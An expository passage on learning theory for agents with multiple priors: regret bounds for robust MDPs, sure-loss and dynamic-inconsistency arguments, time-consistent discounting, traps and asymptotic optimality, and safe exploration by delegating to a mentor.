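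$$\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H},\bar M)=\min_{p}\max_{q}\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}f^{M}(a')-f^{\bar M}(a)\big]\;:\;\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2\Big\}.$$

The agent picks a distribution $p$ over actions, and an adversary then picks weights $q$ over the hypotheses that add up to at most 1. Both expectations use these weights. The adversary tries to make the reward promised under the hypotheses much larger than the reward the agent expects to earn, but has to keep the hypotheses close to the estimate. A hypothesis at twice the permitted squared distance can still be included, but with at most half the weight. With a hard cutoff instead, Appel and Kosoy could not bound the regret for hypotheses just beyond it. They write $\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H})$ for the coefficient under the worst possible estimate.

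Their algorithm makes a new estimate in each round, solves this minimisation and draws its action from the resulting $p$. It also drops hypotheses that have drifted too far from the estimates. With a failure probability of $\delta$, its regret is at most

$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_{\varepsilon}(\mathcal{H})+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{b/T},$$

where $b$ limits the total squared error of the estimates and $\alpha$ limits how far they overstate the reward.

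For a finite class, the estimates can come from a simulated prediction market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts don't fit it. Another bettor profits if the forecasts overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. No bettor's wealth can exceed that total, so neither kind of error can continue for long. With 1,000 hypotheses and $\delta=0.01$, $b$ is only about 12.

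Appel and Kosoy also prove a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm, but it doesn't match the upper bound. The following growth rates show the gap, omitting the estimation term and logarithmic factors.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | $T^{1/2}$ | none from this theorem |
| $\varepsilon^{1/2}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{1/2}$ |
| $\varepsilon^{1/3}$ | $T^{5/6}$ | $T^{3/4}$ |

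After a million rounds, the bounds in the second row differ by a factor of about 30. Despite this gap, they determine whether an agent can learn at a reasonable rate, meaning that its regret stays below $T^p$ for some fixed $p < 1$. No algorithm can achieve this if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$. If the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power and the agent can make good enough estimates, the algorithm achieves it.

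Their most concrete result is for *robust* MDPs, in which each state and action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, the regret is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{S^3AT},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The rewards are on a scale on which some permitted behaviour of the environment keeps the expected total for the rest of an episode at 1 or less. The best earlier bound grew like $T^{2/3}$, so the new one is better in the long run. After allowing for a difference in how the two results scale rewards, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only when $T$ exceeds $S^7A$. With ten states and two actions, that takes 20 million episodes.

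The algorithm is also not computationally efficient. As of June 2025, Appel and Kosoy listed as an open question whether any polynomial-time algorithm could achieve regret that grows like $\sqrt{T}$ in this setting. Such an algorithm exists for learning two-player zero-sum games, which are mathematically equivalent to robust MDPs, but it has to observe the opponent's actions. In a robust MDP, the opponent stands for everything the agent's hypotheses leave open, such as the intentions of the people around a household robot, and the agent sees only the results.

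## Whether an agent with several priors can be exploited

The main objection to acting on a set of priors is that a bookmaker could exploit the agent without knowing anything about the world that the agent doesn't know. The bookmaker offers several bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. This sure-loss argument has four premises:

1. The agent accepts every bet that it rates above declining.
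2. It rates each bet on its own, ignoring any other bets it holds or expects.
3. Holding two bets is the same as holding their sum.
4. It is irrational to accept bets whose sum loses in every outcome, or to refuse bets whose sum gains in every outcome.

Suppose an agent thinks outcome 1 could have any probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The optimist rates a bet by its highest expected payoff over these probabilities, and the pessimist by its lowest.

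| Bet | Expected payoff at 0.4 | Expected payoff at 0.6 | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −1.2) | −0.32 | 0.12 | accepts | refuses |
| (−1.2, 1) | 0.12 | −0.32 | accepts | refuses |
| (1, −0.8) | −0.08 | 0.28 | accepts | refuses |
| (−0.8, 1) | 0.28 | −0.08 | accepts | refuses |

The bets with a stake of 1.2 add up to (−0.2, −0.2), so the optimist loses 0.2 whatever happens. The bets with a stake of 0.8 add up to (0.2, 0.2), so the pessimist passes up a sure gain of 0.2. An agent with a single probability makes neither mistake. It accepts (1, −1.2) only if its probability for outcome 1 is at least 0.545, and (−1.2, 1) only if that probability is at most 0.455, so it never accepts both. It always accepts at least one of the bets with a stake of 0.8, because it accepts (1, −0.8) if the probability is above 0.444 and (−0.8, 1) if it is below 0.556.

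### Bets that arrive one at a time

Sunehag and Hutter reply that an agent takes one bet at a time. This reply works if each bet pays out before the next one arrives, because the agent then knows the outcome and can decline a losing bet on it. It doesn't work if the bookmaker offers (−1.2, 1) a minute after (1, −1.2), while the outcome is still unknown.

The optimist's better defence is to reject the second premise. If it already holds (1, −1.2), it can compare keeping only that bet, which it rates at 0.12, with holding both bets, which it rates at −0.2. It therefore declines the other bet. The same reasoning covers any sequence of trades, as long as the agent's set of priors doesn't change. The agent starts with nothing, which it rates at 0, and makes no trade that lowers the rating of its combined holdings. A sure loss has a negative rating, so the agent cannot end up with one. A reinforcement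 learning agent makes this comparison automatically if its value calculation includes the payoffs still to come from earlier bets.

The pessimist refuses (1, −0.8) because the worst expected payoff is −0.08, and it later refuses (−0.8, 1) for the same reason. To collect the sure gain from accepting both, it has to anticipate the later offer when it decides about the earlier one.

Learning can limit the losses of an optimist that rates each bet separately. Suppose the bookmaker offers both losing bets on each of a long series of draws from the same source. If the agent's only hypotheses are 0.4 and 0.6 and one of them is true, the likelihood test with a threshold of 0.001 removes the false one after about 85 draws, by which time the agent has lost about 17 in total. With only one probability left, it no longer accepts both bets. But if each round concerns a new, unrelated question, on which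 the agent again considers every probability from 0.4 to 0.6 possible, it loses 0.2 per round indefinitely.

Sunehag and Hutter also argue that an agent may have to accept bets to learn. This argument can justify accepting either bet but not both, because accepting one is enough to reveal the outcome.

### Elga's two bets

In *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, Elga (2010) argues that perfectly rational agents have exact probabilities, using an example in which an agent forgoes a sure gain. Let $H$ be a proposition, such as "it will rain tomorrow". Bet A loses $10 if $H$ is true and wins $15 otherwise. Bet B wins $15 if $H$ is true and loses $10 otherwise. The agent knows that it will be offered A and then B, and that its opinion about $H$ won't change in between. Accepting both guarantees a profit of $5.

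Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent accepts at least one of the bets. He doesn't argue for this beyond asking readers to imagine someone who refuses both. An agent with an exact probability for $H$ always accepts at least one, since A is attractive below 60% and B above 40%. But suppose the agent's probability for $H$ ranges from 10% to 80%, and its rule permits any action that is best under at least one prior. The rule then permits refusing A, because of the prior of 80%, and refusing B, because of the prior of 10%. Thompson sampling could make the same mistake of refusing both if it drew a new hypothesis before each bet, which is a reason to keep each draw for a whole effective horizon.

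Elga considers several ways to repair such a rule. The agent could bet as if its probability were the midpoint, 45%, but if the evidence is too vague to fix a probability, it is odd for it to fix exact betting odds. The agent could narrow its range to between 60% and 80% after refusing A, and so accept B, but refusing a bet is not evidence about the weather. The agent could also plan to accept B if it refuses A. Elga objects that such a plan gives someone who cares only about money no reason to treat B differently, since B has the same consequences as if nobody had offered A.

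The maximin rule needs none of these repairs. Sahlin and Weirich, in *Unsharp sharpness*, defended it against Elga's argument, and Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded the point. Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, sets out the calculation:

| Earlier decision | Worst case if the agent accepts B | Worst case if it refuses B |
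|---|---|---|
| Accepted A | 5 | −5 |
| Refused A | −7.5 | 0 |

A pessimist accepts B if it has accepted A and refuses B otherwise. If it knows this when it is offered A, it is choosing between a sure $5 and nothing, so it accepts both bets.

Chandler proves in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that maximin accepts at least one of these bets for any range of probabilities. The proof requires the agent to be certain that it will follow its rule, remember its earlier choice and keep the same opinion about $H$. Permissive rules can still refuse both bets under these assumptions. Chandler leaves the optimistic rule open, but a short calculation shows that it always accepts at least one bet. Let $b$ be the highest probability the agent considers possible for $H$. If $b$ is above 0.4, an optimist that refused A would accept B, because it values B at $25b-10$, which is positive. If $b$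 is 0.4 or less, the optimist accepts A, because it values accepting A at 5 or more and refusing A at 0.

Mahtani objects that people with imprecise probabilities can't predict their own bets in this way. Someone with no firm opinion about whether it will rain on a distant date might decide on a whim whether to accept a bet on it. This objection is serious for maximin as an account of human agents, but much weaker against a program that applies a fixed rule to a set of priors it can inspect, although such a program must use computation to predict its own later choices.

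### A plan that the agent reverses

So far the agent's opinion has stayed the same between bets. A learning agent constantly changes its opinion, which causes a problem that counting its holdings doesn't solve.

*Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) describes an urn with 120 balls, of which 40 are black and the rest are red or yellow. Suppose the agent thinks that between 30 and 50 are red. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent bets on black or red and receives 1 if the bet is correct.

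If the agent plans to bet on red, it wins with 80 of the 120 balls, however many are yellow. If it plans to bet on black, it wins with 70 balls in the worst case, when only 30 are yellow. Before the draw, the maximin agent therefore plans to bet on red. It then learns that the ball is not yellow and updates each prior separately by Bayes' rule.

| Bet | Worst case before the draw | Worst case after "not yellow" |
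|---|---|---|
| Black | 70/120 ≈ 0.583 | 40/90 ≈ 0.444 |
| Red | 80/120 ≈ 0.667 | 30/70 ≈ 0.429 |

The agent now prefers black and reverses its plan, even though it had planned for this message. Economists call this *dynamic inconsistency*. It happens because the worst case for red changes. Before the draw, fewer red balls meant more yellow ones, which also paid. Once yellow is ruled out, fewer red balls only make the bet on red less likely to pay.

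A bookmaker can turn this reversal into a sure loss. Suppose the agent starts committed to black. It will pay 0.05 before the draw to switch to red, since $0.667-0.05$ is more than 0.583. If the ball isn't yellow, it will pay another 0.01 to switch back, since $0.444-0.01$ is more than 0.429. It ends up with what its original bet would have paid, minus 0.05 if the ball is yellow and 0.06 if it isn't.

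An agent that foresees the reversal won't pay for two switches, but it still has a reason to waste money on avoiding the message. It knows it will choose black if it waits for the message, so waiting is worth 0.583, while betting on red beforehand is worth 0.667. It will therefore pay up to 0.083 to bet before hearing the message. Paying always leaves it worse off than hearing the message for free and betting on red anyway. In his errata, Elga calls this willingness to pay to avoid relevant information a drawback of maximin.

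The optimist has the same problem if yellow pays nothing. Before the draw, it prefers red, which could win with 50 of 120 balls, to black, which wins with 40. After learning that the ball is not yellow, it prefers black, which could win with 40 of 70 balls, to red, which could win with 50 of 90. With the same fees of 0.05 and 0.01, it is then sure to lose. Sunehag and Hutter's optimist can be exploited this way because it updates each stochastic hypothesis separately and chooses a new policy at every step.

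An optimist can't be exploited this way if all its hypotheses are deterministic. Each trade then leaves it at least as well off under its favourite hypothesis, and no later message consistent with that hypothesis rules it out. A series of trades therefore can't leave the agent worse off under every hypothesis.

### Ways to keep to the plan

Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, show which sets of priors avoid reversals under the maximin rule. Suppose the agent will learn which of the events $F_1,\dots,F_n$ has occurred. A set $P$ of priors is *rectangular* if

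$$\sum_{i} m(F_i)\,p_i(\,\cdot\mid F_i)\in P\qquad\text{for all } m,p_1,\dots,p_n\in P.$$

A set of priors is rectangular if the agent can combine one prior's probabilities for the messages with the beliefs that any other priors in the set would give after each message, and the result is always in the set. If there are several stages, this must hold at each one. Epstein and Schneider prove that, under their other axioms, maximin preferences are dynamically consistent exactly when the set is rectangular and the agent updates each prior by Bayes' rule.

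The urn's set isn't rectangular, because the number of yellow balls determines the number of red ones. The smallest rectangular set that contains it combines any probability of yellow from 1/4 to 5/12 with any probability of red, given "not yellow", from 3/7 to 5/9. With this larger set, the worst case before the draw is about 0.571 for red and 0.583 for black, so the agent plans to bet on black and does so.

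The drawback of the larger set is that it includes priors under which the urn holds anywhere from about 31 to 51 black balls, although the agent knows that there are exactly 40. The agent therefore gives up a plan that it knows wins with probability two thirds for one that may win with a probability of only 0.583.

*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) points out that a set can also be rectangular for one order in which information arrives and not for another. This is a difficulty for a reinforcement learning agent because its actions affect what it learns and when. The agent can avoid it by choosing a separate credal set for each history and action, as in a robust MDP, but this again discards any knowledge that links them. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (2014) gives a game with several players in which rectangular sets cannot make every player dynamically consistent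 if the players' beliefs must also be consistent with one another.

Hanany and Klibanoff keep the original set of priors but update only some of them, chosen so that the original plan remains best. When yellow pays 1, the agent can keep the priors that give black a probability between 4/9 and 1/2 after the message, and it still prefers red. When yellow pays nothing, it can keep the priors that give black a probability between 1/2 and 4/7, and it still prefers black. The agent's beliefs after the message therefore depend on which bets were available and which one it chose.

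The infra-Bayesian update keeps all the priors and carries forward the value of the branches that the observation has ruled out. Aryal and colleagues represent each prior as a pair $(\mu,b)$, where $\mu$ assigns weights to histories and $b$ is a fixed amount of value, initially 0. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the others, and let $g$ be the total reward in each history. The update is

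$$(\mu,\,b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\mu L,\;\; b+\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[(1-L)\,g]\big).$$

In the urn example, let $\alpha$ be the prior probability of red. After the agent observes "not yellow", the remaining weights are 1/3 for black and $\alpha$ for red. Since yellow would have paid 1, the offset $b$ is the prior probability of yellow, $2/3-\alpha$. Betting on black is then worth $1-\alpha$, which is 0.583 in the worst case, and betting on red is worth 2/3 for every $\alpha$. These values are the same as before the draw, so the agent keeps to its plan. The full procedure also rescales the values, which doesn't change their order. With only one prior, the update reduces to Bayes' rule.

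A drawback is that the agent needs to know what it would have received in situations that can no longer arise. If yellow had paid nothing, the offset would be zero, and the same message would lead the agent to bet on black. The agent therefore has no single probability for red that is independent of the payoffs. Elga's objection to planning applies here too, because the agent makes different choices in two situations whose remaining consequences are identical. A designer can reply that the rule does what it should, since in the worst case, as assessed before the draw, an agent that keeps to its plan gets 0.667 and one that reconsiders gets 0.583.

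### When the single-prior agent changes its mind

An agent with one prior avoids both the sure loss from a set of bets and the reversal in the urn example if it updates by Bayes' rule. Its expected payoff before a message is the average of its expected payoffs after each possible message, so a switch that looks worthwhile after the message also looked worthwhile beforehand. This protects the agent only from losing in every outcome, and a bookmaker who knows more than the agent can still expect to make money from it.

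But an agent with one prior can also reverse its plans because of how it discounts future rewards. Many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but would take $100 today over $110 tomorrow. *Hyperbolic* discounting produces this pattern by giving a reward $n$ days away a weight of $1/(1+\kappa n)$, where a larger $\kappa$ means more impatience. With $\kappa=1$, the $110 is worth $110/32\approx 3.44$ today and the $100 is worth $100/31\approx 3.23$. Thirty days later, the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth 55.

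Suppose such an agent is due to receive $100 on day 30. It will pay 20 cents now to exchange this for $110 on day 31. On day 30, it will pay $10 to reverse the exchange. It ends up with $90 on day 30, minus the 20 cents it paid earlier, when it could have had $100 by doing nothing. No probabilities are involved, so having a single prior and updating it by Bayes' rule would not prevent the loss.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, determined exactly which discount functions avoid such reversals. Let $d^k_t$ be the weight that the agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. Its plans are time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each $k$, there is a constant $\alpha_k$ such that

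$$d^k_t=\alpha_k\,d^1_t\qquad\text{for all } t\ge k.$$

The condition is sufficient because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best. It is also necessary, because if the relative weight of two dates changed, the agent would reverse its preference between some reward on one date and a suitably larger or smaller reward on the other.

If the weights depend only on the delay, only geometric discounting is time-consistent. Time consistency requires that moving one step forward in time multiply every weight by the same factor, so each weight must be a fixed multiple of the previous one. If the weights can depend on the date, other discount schemes can also be time-consistent. For example, an agent that always gives step $t$ a weight of $1/t^2$ never reverses a plan, even though its effective horizon grows with age. Pitis derives his variable discount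 factor from axioms that include a form of dynamic consistency.

Planning a fixed number of steps ahead is not time-consistent. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that counts only the current reward and the next one. At each step $t$ it can take a reward of $t/(t+1)$ or wait. At the first step it passes up 1/2 to wait for 2/3, and at the second it passes up 2/3 to wait for 3/4. It keeps waiting and never receives anything. An agent with geometric discounting waits for a while and then takes the reward.

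Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter show that the agent's loss, judged by its initial weights, is at most the sum of the changes in its weights over time, plus a small remainder for the distant future. Rounding errors in a geometric discount factor therefore cause little loss, and so does cutting off the plan at a sufficiently distant step.

An agent that knows how its weights will change can treat its future selves as other players in a game. In one of Lattimore and Hutter's examples, the agent can take a reward worth 8 by its present weights or continue. If it continues, it can later choose between outcomes worth 9 and 5 by its present weights, but by then it will prefer the one worth 5. It therefore takes the 8, and it would give up as much as 1 to bind itself to continuing and choosing the outcome worth 9. Lattimore and Hutter prove that there is always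 a policy from which no future self wants to deviate, but there may be several. For the agent that keeps waiting, one such policy takes the reward at odd steps and another at even steps. They consider this a further reason to choose time-consistent discounting from the start.

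## What performance guarantees prove when mistakes are permanent

An agent can avoid every sure loss, keep to all its plans and still make a mistake it can never repair. A performance guarantee should show that the agent also does well in its environment. How much the guarantee proves depends on what it compares the agent with.

### Heaven and hell

Hutter's heaven-and-hell example, from *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, has two buttons and two possible environments. In one environment, the left button leads to a reward of 1 forever (heaven) and the right button to a reward of 0 forever (hell). In the other, the buttons are swapped. The first press permanently determines the agent's rewards, and the agent cannot tell beforehand which environment it is in.

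Suppose the agent presses the left button with probability $p$. Over $m$ steps, its expected regret is $(1-p)m$ in the first environment and $pm$ in the second. The larger of these is at least $m/2$, so every agent loses at least half the available reward, in expectation, in one of the two environments. More computing power or more steps would not lower this fraction below half.

None of the decision rules helps either. Both buttons have the same best case and the same worst case, so the optimist and the maximin agent are indifferent between them. An expected-value agent presses the button its prior favours, and ends up in hell if the prior is wrong.

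Hutter uses the example to show that the complexity of the true environment doesn't bound an agent's losses, although it does bound errors in sequence prediction. Both environments have very short programs, yet the loss is as large as it could be. A guarantee that holds in every environment therefore has to compare the agent with a weaker standard than the policy that is best from the first step.

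### Passing the test by self-destruction

Asymptotic optimality and sample complexity set a weaker standard, comparing the agent's performance with the best it can still achieve. Sunehag and Hutter object that an agent can then become optimal by destroying itself, if it is able to.

Judged by sample complexity, destroying a machine can be a much better policy than learning to use it. For example, suppose a machine has 1,000 numbered buttons and a red one. One numbered button gives a reward of 1 at every press, the others give nothing, and the red button destroys the machine. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent that tries the numbered buttons in order can make 999 errors, because until it reaches the right button its value is at least 1 below the best attainable value of 10. An agent that presses the red button immediately makes only one error, because no policy can earn anything afterwards.

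A trap can even make asymptotic optimality easier to achieve, as Leike and Hutter note, because the best policy inside it may be very simple. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues add in *On Thompson Sampling and Asymptotic Optimality* that the criterion ignores any finite initial period, so an agent could waste its first billion steps and still meet it.

### Why a curious agent is eventually destroyed

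These examples show that asymptotic optimality permits self-destruction. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that in a dangerous environment it comes close to requiring it. Their theorem has three premises, with values on a scale from 0 to 1:

1. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, including those that involve chance.
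2. The true environment contains no heaven, meaning that the agent's value never approaches 1. The agent may still receive the maximum reward infinitely often.
3. Some event $E$ stays *accessible*. A situation that a program can recognise keeps recurring, and from there a particular computable policy, followed for $k$ steps, would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$.

$E$ therefore happens with probability one. If $E$ is the agent's destruction, the agent is either destroyed or reaches a point after which destruction is no longer accessible. Cohen and colleagues call an agent that reaches such a point incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world can normally find some way to destroy itself.

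The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything infinitely often. Suppose it earns 0.5 per step and only ever presses button C $n$ times. Another computable environment is identical until press $n+1$, which leads to a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that press, so it observes and does the same things in both environments. In the second environment, its value stays at 0.5 while the best attainable value is 1, which contradicts the first premise. For a policy that takes several steps, the argument proceeds one step at a time. If the agent gets within one step of completing the policy infinitely often, it must also complete it infinitely often.

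This proof also applies to agents that act randomly, unlike Lattimore and Hutter's proof about deterministic agents. Their second environment changes at a fixed time, and an agent that explores at random can still be exploring after that. In this proof, the environment changes on a particular attempt, no matter when the agent makes it.

Each attempt at the dangerous policy causes $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$, so the chance of avoiding $E$ over $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, this bound is about 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. On the harsh version of the three-button machine, a single press of C causes $E$ by burning out the circuit.

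A second theorem covers weakly asymptotically optimal agents, provided the opportunities for $E$ take up a positive share of the agent's time. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if the environment contains a heaven. The second premise therefore isn't needed for these agents.

The word "incapacitated" is easier to question, because an event also counts as inaccessible if the danger shrinks towards zero from one opportunity to the next. An agent that faces risks of 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on has about a 98% chance of surviving for ever, and there may be nothing wrong with it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an event can become inaccessible for reasons unrelated to incapacity.

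But the first premise is the most open to doubt, because it isn't clear that anyone should want an agent to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. The proof needs an environment for each possible number of attempts. If the only hypotheses are the generous and harsh machines, an agent can test B, settle on B or A, and be strongly asymptotically optimal on both machines without ever pressing C. The agent's safety depends on ruling out a machine on which the next press of C would differ from all earlier ones.

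People often rule out such possibilities without testing them. As a child, one of the three authors wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

Cohen and colleagues therefore find it reasonable that AIXI can stop exploring, and they illustrate this with a small Bayesian agent. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that the change never comes, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to a change at step $i$. With $\gamma=0.9$, trying the uncertain action at step 0 is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for the safe action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing,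 the probability that the change never comes rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.455, so the agent stops trying it. If the change comes at step 200, the agent will miss half the available reward from then on, even though its decision was sound given its evidence.

### Environments that forgive

The usual way to make guarantees meaningful is to assume that mistakes can be repaired. In an ergodic MDP, the agent can always return to any state it has left. Ryabko and Hutter (2008) point out in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* that the agent only needs to be able to get back to the same level of reward, not the same state.

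They call an environment *recoverable* if, after any history that can occur, some policy still achieves the best long-run average reward. (More exactly, they use the upper limit of the average, so the average can keep dipping.) Recovery can be slow, however. For example, a machine might jam after a mistake at step $k$ and take another $k$ steps to clear. An agent that makes such a mistake at step 1,000,000 has lost half its reward by step 2,000,000, and an agent that keeps exploring may do this repeatedly.

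*Value-stable* environments also allow fast recovery. Ryabko and Hutter compare two people. One acts optimally from the start, while the other takes $k$ arbitrary actions and then learns how the environment works. The environment is value-stable if the latecomer can match the other's later rewards except for a loss that becomes negligible compared with $k$. Formally, after any history of $k$ steps there is a policy whose reward $R_n$ over the next $n$ steps satisfies

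$$P\big(R^{*}_n-R_n > d(k,\varepsilon)+n\varepsilon\big)\le\varphi(n,\varepsilon),$$

where $R^{*}_n$ is the reward of the person who made no mistakes, $d(k,\varepsilon)/k$ goes to zero as $k$ grows, and the sum of $\varphi(n,\varepsilon)$ over all $n$ is finite. The jamming machine would pass if it took only $\sqrt{k}$ steps to clear, or 1,000 steps after a mistake at step 1,000,000. Every ergodic MDP is value-stable.

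For any countable class of value-stable environments, Ryabko and Hutter construct a policy whose average reward approaches the best possible in every environment in the class. The policy acts on one hypothesis about its environment and regularly tests others under which it could earn a higher average. These tests don't reduce its long-run average because recovering from them takes a vanishing share of its time. For classes that are only recoverable, Ryabko and Hutter prove that some policy's average reward gets arbitrarily close to the best possible infinitely often, but may not stay there.

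For environments where mistakes can be permanent, they lower the target to the worst-case optimal value, which is the best that a perfectly informed agent could still do after the worst possible history. In the heaven-and-hell example, this is the value of hell, so every agent reaches the target.

### From asymptotic optimality to low regret

With discounted rewards, Leike and colleagues call an environment $\nu$ recoverable if

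$$\sup_{\pi}\Big|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_{\nu}}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\big[V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\big]\Big|\to 0\quad\text{as }t\to\infty.$$

This compares an agent that has followed the best policy $\pi^{*}_{\nu}$ all along with one that switches to it at step $t$ after behaving as badly as possible. The difference in their prospects must shrink to zero as $t$ grows.

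They give a short proof that asymptotic optimality in mean then implies sublinear regret. An asymptotically optimal agent eventually does nearly as well as is possible from its own history. By recoverability, this is nearly as well as is possible from any rival's history. So from some step $t_0$ on, no rival's discounted future reward exceeds the agent's by more than a small $\varepsilon$. A lemma then limits the agent's total loss over $m$ steps to at most one point for each of the first $t_0$ steps, about $\varepsilon$ for each step after that, and slightly more than one point for each step of its effective horizon.

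For $\gamma=0.9$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $t_0=1{,}000$, the regret after a million steps is at most about 11,000, or 0.011 per step. Since $\varepsilon$ can be arbitrarily small, the average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps grows.

The converse is false, because an agent can have sublinear regret without being asymptotically optimal in mean. For example, an agent that pulls the worse of two arms only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on makes 20 mistakes in the first million steps, so its regret grows very slowly. But at those steps, the gap between its value and the optimal value never shrinks to zero.

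Recoverability is a strong assumption even when no mistake does permanent damage. On the original two-button machine, B gives a reward of 1 only from the third consecutive press. With $\gamma=0.9$, an agent in the middle of a run of B presses can expect a discounted total reward of 10, while one that has just pressed A can expect at most 8.1. This difference is the same at every step, so the machine isn't recoverable, even though a mistake leads to only two unrewarded presses. The difference doesn't shrink because the agent's horizon never grows under geometric discounting.

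Leike and colleagues suggest discount weights of $e^{-\sqrt{t}}/\sqrt{t}$, under which the horizon lengthens with age. The two lost presses then reduce value by about 1% of the best value at step 10,000 and 0.1% at step 1,000,000, and the machine is recoverable. Under these weights, any finite-state partially observable MDP is also recoverable if the agent can get from any state to any other, ignoring states that it eventually leaves for good whatever it does. A burnt-out circuit is unrecoverable under any discount scheme.

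### Adding rationality, or caution, to the bounds

If the environment may contain traps, Sunehag and Hutter want an agent to satisfy their rationality axioms as well as an error bound. The axioms exclude the red button. Trying the numbered buttons in order yields some reward under every hypothesis, while the red button yields none, so choosing it amounts to accepting a sure loss. But the weak axioms allow any gamble that succeeds under at least one hypothesis. They let the optimist press C on the three-button machine, and they permit either button in the heaven and hell example. Sunehag and Hutter accept this because they hold that nothing can prevent disaster in general.

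Their hybrid rule excludes potentially disastrous actions, then chooses optimistically among the rest. The error bounds still hold, but only relative to what the remaining actions can achieve. On a generous machine, excluding C keeps the circuit safe and lowers the best value only modestly, from 10 to 8.1.

In the heaven-and-hell example, the hybrid rule excludes both buttons, so it doesn't help the agent choose between them. An agent that considers every computable environment possible has this problem at every step, because for any action there is a computable environment in which that action leads to hell. The hybrid rule works only if the designer can justify a much smaller set of hypotheses.

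### Learning from an adviser who avoids traps

An agent that can't recover from its mistakes may be able to learn from someone who knows how to avoid them. Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, a Bayesian agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information Mentee expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. If its horizon is bounded, its value eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor goes to zero. When Mentee acts for itself, it maximises expected reward, so it would press C if it were confident enough that the machine was generous. For added protection, Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent judges its own actions by their worst case.

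Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved a regret bound against the best policy, not just against the adviser. The agent has $N$ hypotheses, each of which describes both an MDP with finitely many states and the adviser's policy. At every step the agent acts or delegates. The adviser must meet two conditions in every state:

- it never takes an action that reduces the reward attainable in the long run, and
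- it takes an optimal long-term action with probability greater than some $\epsilon>0$.

The agent draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy for it over a fixed number of steps, as in Thompson sampling. It drops hypotheses whose probability has become too low. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it; otherwise, it delegates to the adviser.

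In the heaven and hell example, no button passes this check at first, so the agent delegates. The adviser presses the button that leads to heaven, which also refutes the other hypothesis. The adviser can be poor in other respects. For example, if every action is safe, an adviser that acts at random is good enough, and the agent learns to outperform it.

As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the bound on the agent's average loss shrinks in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$, and the number of delegations grows like $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. A horizon 10,000 times longer therefore reduces the bound by a factor of ten but requires ten times as many delegations. The bound grows faster than $N^{3/2}$. With ten hypotheses, two actions and $\epsilon=0.1$, it falls below a tenth of the maximum reward only if the horizon is at least about 300 billion steps, even if its unspecified constant is as low as 1.

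### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Kosoy's agent can eventually see the adviser act in every state that matters, because there are finitely many such states. A robot in the real world rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether a new situation is similar enough to one where it has already received advice.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied this problem with catastrophe as the only concern. The payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of surviving throughout. They assume *local generalisation*, which means that the mentor's action in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $\mu_t(s,a)$ the payoff for action $a$ in situation $s$, then

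$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

for some constant $L$. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be nearly as good for a similar spot of 3.1 mm.

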